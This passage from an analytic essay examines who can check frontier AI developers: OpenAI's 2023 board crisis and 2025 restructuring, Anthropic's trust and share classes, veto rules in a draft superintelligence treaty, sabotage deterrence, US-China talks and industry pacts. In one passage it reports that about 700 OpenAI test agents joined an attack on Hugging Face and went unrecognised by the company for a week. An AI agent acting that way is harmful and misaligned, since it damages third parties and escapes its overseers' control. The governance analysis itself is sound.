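OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, although *OpenAI email archives*, a collection that includes court exhibits, also contains the passage about dictatorship. The emails are better evidence of what the founders feared than of why the talks failed, since several founders wanted to lead the company. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* notes that Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman in the same message, asking why he wanted so much to be chief executive and whether he had political goals.

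In one disagreement that became important later, Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They replied that the company would matter far more than any individual once it was on track to build AGI.

### Five days in November 2023

In 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The nonprofit's board controlled the company. The directors chose their own successors, so no shareholder could vote them out. A majority of the directors could dismiss the chief executive.

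By November 2023 the board had six directors. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with these three against Altman, which gave them the four votes they needed.

- Friday 17 November: The four dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them but, as Fortune (2023) reported, gave no details. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, heard the news minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.
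- Saturday 18 November: Investors and senior managers pressed the board to bring Altman back. The chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or to the company's safety practices.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman went to the office to negotiate, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Just before midnight Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI group there.
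- Monday 20 November: Employees published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, they wrote, had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. About 500 people had signed by the morning, and more than 700 of roughly 770 eventually did. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.
- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, the economist Larry Summers, and D'Angelo.

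Of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, only D'Angelo kept his seat. Altman returned without a seat but rejoined the board in March 2024.

### What the board lacked

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They had little else.

| What OpenAI needed | Who could withhold it |
|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | The staff, nearly all of whom threatened to leave |
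| Computing power | Microsoft, whose data centres ran OpenAI's models |
| Money | Microsoft and other investors, who wanted Altman back |
| A chief executive whom the staff would follow | Altman, since Murati supported him and Shear was a stranger |

Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, and Nadella said publicly that Microsoft could continue the work if OpenAI disappeared. A board that controls the only copy of a model can at least threaten to withhold it. But if OpenAI's directors had wrecked the company, the same people could have continued the same research at Microsoft, whose board had no duty to humanity.

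Employees also had a financial reason to resist. They were about to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Boix and Svolik's model helps explain the speed of the revolt. By Monday afternoon, signing was safer than not signing, because Microsoft's offer had brought the model's penalty for a failed rebellion close to zero and the public count of signatures meant that nobody had to guess how many others would join.

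### Was it a defeat for oversight?

One reading is that the board was a check on Altman and that the people who controlled the staff and the computing power defeated it. The directors dismissed Altman using the power that the founders had given them for this purpose. Within five days he was back, and most of them were gone. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. According to OpenAI's summary of the findings, the old board had acted within its broad discretion.

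On the rival reading, the directors made a serious decision badly, and the people it affected were right to resist. The directors did not warn Microsoft, gave the staff one vague sentence and could not keep the support of their own interim chief executive or of Sutskever. WilmerHale, in the same summary, said that they had acted hastily, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that his conduct did not require his removal, and that the removal resulted from a loss of trust rather than worries about product safety. According to the staff letter, the board had also told managers that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with its mission.

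OpenAI, which Altman was running again, published only a summary of the review. Later accounts include information the staff had not seen when they signed the letter, and they also make the directors' distrust look less arbitrary. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety procedures and that she and others had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had prepared a 52-page memo on Altman's conduct for the outside directors.

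If the board had explained its decision more fully, fewer employees would probably have signed the letter supporting Altman. But Microsoft would still have owned the data centres, and the effect of his absence on the value of employees' shares would have been the same. The poor explanation accounts for why the revolt was nearly unanimous, while the data centres and shares account for why the board could not have survived even a much smaller one. OpenAI would still have been in serious trouble if only a third of its researchers had left for Microsoft.

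The episode also showed that Musk was right when he said in the 2017 argument that the ability to leave was a great power, but it worked only because hundreds of people used it together and had somewhere to go.

### The settlement of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the change, says this would have left the nonprofit with no more control than any other minority shareholder. But OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose duties include protecting charitable assets. After nearly a year of talks, OpenAI announced a different arrangement on 28 October 2025.

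The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47 percent. Special voting rights let the Foundation appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or sell major assets.

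The company's directors are not allowed to consider shareholders' financial interests when deciding on safety and security. A safety committee of the Foundation's board can halt a model's release. It can do so even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. Zico Kolter, the committee's chairman, testified in 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice and met no resistance.

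These are stronger legal powers than OpenAI first offered, but they are held mostly by the company's own directors. Of the Foundation's eight directors in mid-2026, all except Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Any majority of five would therefore have included at least four people voting on their own work as directors of the company. The Foundation's stake, recently worth close to $200 billion, also gives it a financial reason not to restrain the company. A safety decision that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost the Foundation about $20 billion, or twenty times the minimum it plans to spend on grants in a year.

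Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) checks OpenAI against 20 commitments it made to the attorneys general. It rates five as kept, eight as presumably kept, and three as possibly broken. The possibly broken commitments include putting the mission first on safety and giving the nonprofit enough staff. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company for the Foundation. This is a fairly mild verdict from determined opponents of the restructuring, but much of it rests on presumption because the relevant contracts are secret.

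The OpenAI Foundation's board grew during 2026. The Foundation announced that David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, would join its board and the company's. Both men's banks are significant OpenAI customers. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later joined the Foundation's board and its safety committee. The Foundation said that he would only observe meetings of the company's board. He and Kolter can therefore judge the company's decisions without having voted on them.

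Musk had asked a federal court to undo the restructuring and remove Altman and Brockman. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. They did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose (Fortune, 2026). The verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

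The attorneys general got more from OpenAI than Musk did because OpenAI needed their consent before it could act. Musk, who was also running a competitor, was asking a court to reverse what OpenAI had already done. The attorneys general's leverage may have peaked, however. In June 2026 OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). In November Brockman said he thought the company would be ready in 2027 (The Standard, *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales*, 2026). Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's special voting rights and the safety committee's contract will survive the listing.

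### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and tried a different safeguard. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. They cannot dismiss the chief executive themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but they can replace directors who refuse to do so.

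*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that in October 2026 the trust was entitled to four of the board's seven seats but had left one vacant. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust had no majority. The company's charter gave the tie-breaking vote to the chief executive, Dario Amodei, whom the trust might one day need to restrain.

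Later that month Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, which divide the votes as follows.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| T | The trust | Electing and removing a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the vote on general matters, including the other directors |
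| A | The public and other shareholders | The rest of the vote on general matters |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few specified matters |
| N | Mainly business partners | Almost nothing |

The founders' bloc would be new, as The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before. Each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so four of the seven could presumably outvote all public shareholders combined. The bloc is temporary. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most founders have left and the Class F share is gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which companies have used to slow hostile takeovers.

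It is harder to tell who can change the trust itself, because the trust agreement was not public before the filing. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

If he is right, Anthropic's founders and employees have the legal power to overrule its trust by a vote, whereas Altman and his staff had to threaten to destroy OpenAI to defeat its board. Such an override can be defended, because without it nobody could correct trustees who choose their own successors if they became incompetent or fell under someone's influence. But it also means that the trust can restrain the founders only while a good part of the staff would side with it. The trust has never publicly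 opposed the founders on a major decision, so its strength is unknown.

### Selling shares to the world

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes relying even more heavily on shareholders. Under his open global investment model, a company developing AGI would sell shares to people, funds and governments everywhere, including rivals of the United States. A single country might be allowed to own up to 20 percent. The board would meet more often than usual and have its own resources for oversight. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax away its profits.

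Bostrom mainly argues that property rights are older and sturdier than any institution governments could invent for AGI. If powerful people in many countries own part of the company, they all lose when somebody seizes it. Rivals would also have less reason to race, because they could buy a share of the winner.

Bostrom also makes an argument about fairness, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The United States has about 4.2 percent of the world's people. If Americans shared a nationalised project equally and everyone else got nothing, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92, which is very unequal but less so.

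That comparison works for profits but not for control, because Bostrom's own example includes shares with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes. If a company had one 1,000-vote share for every thousand one-vote shares, someone who held all the 1,000-vote shares would have half the votes and about 0.1 percent of the profits. Anthropic's Class F share goes further, with a majority of the general vote and no claim on profits.

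OpenAI's history raises a more basic doubt about spreading ownership across the world. In November 2023 investors wanted Altman back because his dismissal threatened the value of their shares, and wider ownership would give more people that interest. Those owners would help protect the company from seizure by a government, but they would also make it harder to stop a company that ought to stop. Bostrom replies that shareholders might accept lower profits for greater safety because AGI would affect more than their dividends. A large state fund could reason that way, but a person with ten shares has almost no influence on the outcome and would probably hear about the danger only after the vote.

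Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several, but the number also affects how much power employees have over a company's leaders. OpenAI's employees could defy their board because Microsoft was ready to hire them. If there had been only one AGI company, they would have had nowhere comparable to go. A monopoly would therefore strengthen whoever runs the company against its staff, whether that is a cautious board or a reckless chief executive.

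Bostrom's model includes physical powers that OpenAI's directors lacked. He suggests putting data centres in several countries, whose governments could seize them as a last resort if the United States broke its promises, and he mentions a switch that several parties could trigger jointly. These powers would restrain the company's owners and its host country more reliably than votes at an annual meeting. The model might also be improved by adding a regulator whose consent the company needs every year, as the English Crown needed Parliament's consent to its budgets. Such a regulator would keep the leverage that the attorneys general had only once, in the 2025 settlement.

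### OpenAI and the five questions

In November 2023 nobody at OpenAI could act alone. The board could dismiss Altman but could not run the company without its staff, and Microsoft had the computers but needed the researchers. Automating research would end this balance, because a letter from 700 employees would then have little influence. Sutskever and Brockman's prediction that the company would outgrow any individual would then come true, some years later than they expected.

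The Foundation can block a new director, a merger or, through its safety committee, a model release. These powers are legal ones, so if executives refused to comply, the Foundation would need the backing of the attorneys general or a court, which could take months.

Information is the weakest point in the board's oversight, because part-time directors cannot halt something that the company's engineers have not recognised. In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The company did not realise that its own agents were responsible until about a week after the attack, when Hugging Face had already disclosed it. OpenAI has not said what the safety committee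 knew beforehand.

A chief executive could capture seats on the Foundation's board without breaking any rules, because its directors choose their successors. Influencing one round of appointments also influences later rounds. The commitment to keep at least two directors off the company's board limits this a little, but two directors cannot outvote the rest.

It is unclear what happens if the committee is divided, because the contract that would settle the question is not public. The attorneys general's terms describe the committee's power both as a right to approve the company's actions on safety and as a right to require a halt. If the company needs approval, a divided committee prevents a model's release, much as Altman proposed in 2015, but if the committee has to order a halt, the release goes ahead. Kolter's testimony that some models waited while the committee gathered data before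 a "final review" suggests that approval comes first in practice.

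## Vetoes among states and among rival AI companies

An agreement among states or rival companies, like the rules for OpenAI's safety committee, can either require members' approval for an activity to go ahead or allow it unless members order a halt. A veto over use lets any one member prevent the activity, while a veto over restraint lets any one member block an order to stop it.

Suppose three states are deciding whether anyone may train a more powerful model.

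| States that want the training to go ahead | Result under a veto over use | Result under a veto over restraint |
|---|---|---|
| None | No training | No training |
| One | No training | Training |
| Two | No training | Training |
| All three | Training | Training |

A veto over use lets the most cautious state decide, while a veto over restraint lets the most eager one decide. The two rules give opposite results whenever the states disagree, which happens three times out of four if each state is equally likely to be for or against. The two keys for the Thor missiles gave Britain and the United States each a veto over use. A permanent member of the UN Security Council has a veto over restraint, since it can block sanctions against itself.

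### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States tried to remove that protection for countries that built atomic bombs illegally. On 14 June Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Truman's appointee to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. It would also license and inspect other atomic work. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

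Baruch wanted violators punished swiftly, with no permanent member of the Security Council able to veto the punishment. The permanent members would have kept their veto over the Council's other business.

The Soviet Union objected that most UN members usually voted with the United States, so without a veto an American-led majority would judge it. The authority would also have sent foreign inspectors and managers into a closed country. And because the controls would come in stages, the United States would keep its bombs while the Soviet Union opened its mines and gave up its own programme. On 19 June the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. Controls would follow, and the veto would stay.

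The Commission approved a report based on the American plan on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had the veto that Baruch wanted to limit. It used that veto in 1948 against a resolution endorsing the Commission's work, and it tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin might have rejected any plan that stopped his bomb programme, so the dispute over the veto may not have been decisive.

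Dean Acheson, who had overseen the American study that Baruch built on, thought the quarrel over the veto was unnecessary. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide for themselves whether to risk war, whatever the voting rule. They needed a treaty to give them early warning. Acheson's argument is strong when the violator is a superpower, though a lawful vote might still persuade hesitant countries to join in sanctions.

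### A council of two for superintelligence

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition against building superintelligence. The ban would last until people knew how to build it safely, which could take decades. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction. They accept that governments do not yet have the will to sign such a treaty.

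The draft sorts training runs by the number of operations they use:

- Above 10^24 operations, the coalition prohibits training.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10^22, developers can train freely.

The upper limit is the same as in the MAGIC proposal. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times that much computing, so nobody could train another model like it, although people could keep using existing models.

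Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden group of 16 would pass 10^22 operations in less than three weeks but would need almost five years to reach 10^24.

The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough for governments to check on through interviews, whistleblowers and spying.

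A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections, and an Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, would govern the agreement. Neither could outvote the other, so each would have a veto. The council could later admit other powerful states, or states with particular leverage over AI, but Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties must agree to changes, so that the agreement can adapt quickly. If every member has a veto and an independent 80 percent chance of supporting a given change, two members will pass it 64 percent of the time and five members only 33 percent.

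### What happens when one member vetoes a tighter limit

Suppose the technical body finds that models trained with just under 10^24 operations have become dangerous, and it proposes lowering the limit to 10^23. The United States agrees but China vetoes the stricter limit, so the limit stays at 10^24.

Developers can then keep applying for permission to train above 10^23. If the technical body can refuse individual runs on safety grounds, China's veto may have little effect. But if the body has to approve every run whose developer accepts monitoring, the dangerous training continues.

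Delay helps the side that refused. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after four years 10^24 operations would achieve what took about 8 × 10^25 at the start. The limits on research are meant to slow this trend, but if they fail, a fixed computing limit allows more capable systems every year.

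The United States could impose the lower limit on its own companies, but Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American pause. If a member instead proposed raising the limit to 10^25, the other's refusal would be a veto over use, and the stricter limit would stay in place. The same voting rule can therefore favour caution or risk, depending on whether a member proposes raising or lowering the limit.

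The drafters could favour caution in both cases by making the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless both members agreed to hold it. A member that wanted more training would then need the other's consent. But after six years the limit would be about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller groups of chips. Scher and colleagues warn that if algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt anyone could or should monitor them.

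A veto would also make it harder for the council to punish one of its two founders for an open breach. The draft therefore allows members to take protective action themselves after a process for settling disputes. They would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt the violator's AI development.

A state that broke the agreement might succeed quickly. Countries would keep their existing chips in monitored facilities, so a state that expelled the inspectors would already have what it needed to start training. If the coalition instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time so that people can keep using today's AI.

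### Sabotage as an unofficial veto

States can threaten to disrupt each other's AI projects without a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, and a state that expected this would hold back.

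Rival states could start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the centres themselves. Any state capable of such attacks would have a physical veto over the use of advanced AI, whether or not it had signed an agreement.

Nuclear deterrence is a weak comparison because a nuclear attack is obvious and retaliation comes after it. A state that wants to stop a superintelligence has to act before one exists, on evidence about what is happening inside somebody else's computers. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are serving customers or training a far more capable model. A breakthrough in algorithms might leave no outward sign.

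False alarms would be common even with good intelligence. Suppose one large project in 20 is a real bid for dominance, and a state's spies recognise 90 percent of the real bids but also flag 10 percent of the harmless projects. Of every 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 harmless projects. If the state attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of its attacks would hit harmless ones.

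Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that frontier projects are large and hard to keep secret, since rivals can hack them or recruit their staff. This argument is more convincing for commercial projects than for secret government ones. Scher and colleagues think large hidden state facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but could appear once governments understood the stakes.

The other main objection is that an attack could escalate into war. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and either might treat the bombing of a data centre on its soil as the start of a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests building data centres away from cities and telling rivals in advance which actions would lead to which responses. Covert sabotage carries less risk of war but is a weaker deterrent, because a government that blames a failed training run on a software fault gets no warning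 against trying again.

A victim could also blame the wrong country. Even OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the attack on Hugging Face. During a crisis, a government could mistake a similar accident for a rival's sabotage and retaliate.

The threat of sabotage is probably more useful for supporting an agreement than for replacing one. Inspectors would give each side better evidence before deciding whether to attack, and fear of an attack would give both sides a reason to let inspectors in. But the threat would not give states shared control of AI. It might leave them all without superintelligence, or push one to finish building it in secret before the others noticed.

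### What the United States and China have agreed

Talks between the two governments are still far from a treaty or a council. On 22 September 2026, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI at the UN General Assembly, according to the Future of Life Institute's account of the week (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). The day before, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway had declared that AI must stay under human control.

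Three days after Trump's speech, his government announced a dialogue with China on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese use "AI".

In a speech before Trump's November visit to China, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China intended to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other directly of serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

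Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Xinhua's account was vaguer, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). It quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

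The agreement gives neither country a veto over the other. An American officer would approve American operations and a Chinese officer would approve Chinese ones, and neither government could check whether the other's officer had really reviewed an operation before approving it. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar but narrower commitment in November 2024, that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

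Chips give the United States more practical leverage. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese users rent abroad. Bessent said the agreement would not affect competition between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, though he thought it was many years behind. If China succeeds, the United States will lose much of this leverage.

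### The White House accord

The leading American companies have made more written commitments than the two governments. On 29 September 2026, executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance.

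No signatory to the accord can block another's model release. Meta, for example, has no right even to see the audit of an OpenAI model. The auditor works for the company being audited, and the accord sets no technical standards for the audit.

Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* describes how the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, might still punish a company for breaking a public promise. But the promise would have to be clear enough to break. According to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, the 308-word accord sets no deadlines, uses "should" throughout and calls for nothing that the companies do not already do.

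State governments can sue as well. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that it had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing models without necessary safeguards. A large judgment would make companies more careful about their promises, and they might respond by keeping them or by making fewer.

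### A standards body without a law behind it

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI grew out of a more ambitious idea. According to Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led body in July 2026 that would examine frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He modelled it on FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

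Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted federal oversight for their planned standards body, but a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. They then decided to go ahead without the government, as The Information first reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies have not announced what powers it would have to enforce those standards.

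FINRA gets its power from the law. Most American brokers who deal with the public must belong to it, so expulsion can end a broker's business, and a federal agency supervises FINRA's decisions. By contrast, an AI company could leave the Standards Authority and release its model the next day.

Leaving the body might embarrass the company or worry its customers. It would hurt the company more if insurers refused to cover models that had not passed the body's tests, cloud providers refused to run them, or banks and hospitals demanded a certificate before buying. None of this would stop a company from training or using a dangerous model privately, and a model that helps build its successor would do much of its work inside the company.

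### OpenAI's call for shared limits

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on the models themselves. OpenAI wants the industry to restrict how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and to raise the limits as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing.

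The proposed metric is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text. Better models have lower perplexity. Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of one half in one place and one eighth in another. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is one quarter, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four words each time.

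Unlike the computing limits in the draft treaty, a fixed limit on perplexity would not become looser each year as programmers learned to do more with the same chips, because better algorithms also lower perplexity. Developers could also track perplexity during training and stop when a model came close to the limit.

To compare models, companies would have to test them on the same text, which someone would have to keep out of the training data. Later training and better tools can also make a model much more capable without improving its predictions of text, so measuring perplexity alone would miss some dangerous advances. OpenAI proposes using other tests alongside perplexity.

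OpenAI has published its own perplexity results over time, even though they are commercially sensitive. However, its proposal does not name anyone who could check a rival's figures or penalise a company that crossed a threshold. Other companies could respond to a violation by abandoning the limits too, but the violator's only punishment would be the return of the race.

Companies have some reason to want binding limits because a company that stops alone loses ground to its rivals. OpenAI says its pause in September had "a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it by stopping alone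 for six weeks, but would keep its lead if every company stopped for the same six weeks.

### Competition law

A joint pause by AI companies could be illegal in the United States. According to Lawfare, an American site on law and national security, such a pause takes the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. American courts ordinarily treat agreements to limit output as illegal *per se*, meaning that they don't weigh the benefits.

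The companies would argue that their purpose was safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978. The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned competitive bidding by its members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that engineers could not restrict competition on the ground that competition itself was dangerous.

The law therefore restricts the powers that would make a company's veto effective. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed that any one of them could block the others' releases, they would risk prosecution and lawsuits. A court could also refuse to enforce the agreement, so a company that broke it might owe the others nothing. Sharing test methods or incident reports is easier to defend because each company remains free to decide what to sell. Even so, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate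 AI Safety Risks*, warns that fear of an investigation may deter companies from useful cooperation, and examines how American competition policy could allow more of it.

Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the limits itself, since a company that obeys a statute is not conspiring with its rivals. Amodei asked for this on 30 November. He wants the government to be able to halt development of a model that is too powerful to contain, and he wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one.

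The waiting period would be a more dependable safeguard than a halt because it would start automatically. A halt would need an official who understood the danger and was willing to act, and a president could order one company to stop while excusing another. By early December Congress had passed no such law, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a republished Axios article.

### Would the rules shut out newcomers?

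David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape regulation to protect themselves. He argues mainly that audits and risk assessments have fixed costs. A $10 million audit would be 0.1 percent of the budget of a company that spends $10 billion a year, but half the budget of one that spends $20 million. According to AI Central, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also regards the safety campaign as a way to keep competitors out.

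This objection is strong against rules that apply to every model, but much weaker against rules that start at a high level of capability, because a small company adapting a model for hospitals would never reach the threshold. But such a threshold would also exempt small models that anyone can download and alter, and Ya Libnan notes that safety advocates worry about those models.

Unlike an audit, a limit on capability would stop the leading companies first and give newcomers time to catch up. But once several companies had reached the limit, none could win customers with a more capable model, and the companies with the most money and data centres would have the advantage. Established companies could be right that such a limit was needed, but the fact that they could profit from it is a good reason to let someone else set the thresholds.

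### Answers to the five questions

| Question | Draft superintelligence agreement | Standards Authority for Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act alone? | The United States or China, by expelling inspectors and using the chips on its territory | Any company |
| What could the others withhold? | Chips, chipmaking equipment and trade | Certification |
| Could they learn of a breach in time? | Probably for a large training run, but perhaps not for a new algorithm | Only if the company reported it or an auditor noticed |
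| Could one member capture the others' say? | Not the other founder's seat, but perhaps the technical body's staff | The rules for choosing leaders are not public |
| What happens if nobody agrees? | The existing limits stay | Each company decides for itself |

The inspectors and technical staff are the weak point of the draft agreement's council. The council has two members, each with a veto, so neither gains by capturing new seats. But if one member influenced the people who decide which training runs to approve, or what counts as forbidden research, it could get much of what it wanted without a vote. For this reason, the United States and China would each want to carry out their own independent checks, which the draft supports.

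Auditors pose a similar problem for the standards body. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and an auditor with few possible clients cannot easily afford to lose one. The body could reduce this pressure by assigning auditors itself and paying them from a common fund. But if a company failed its audit, the body could do little more than publish the result unless it had legal powers.
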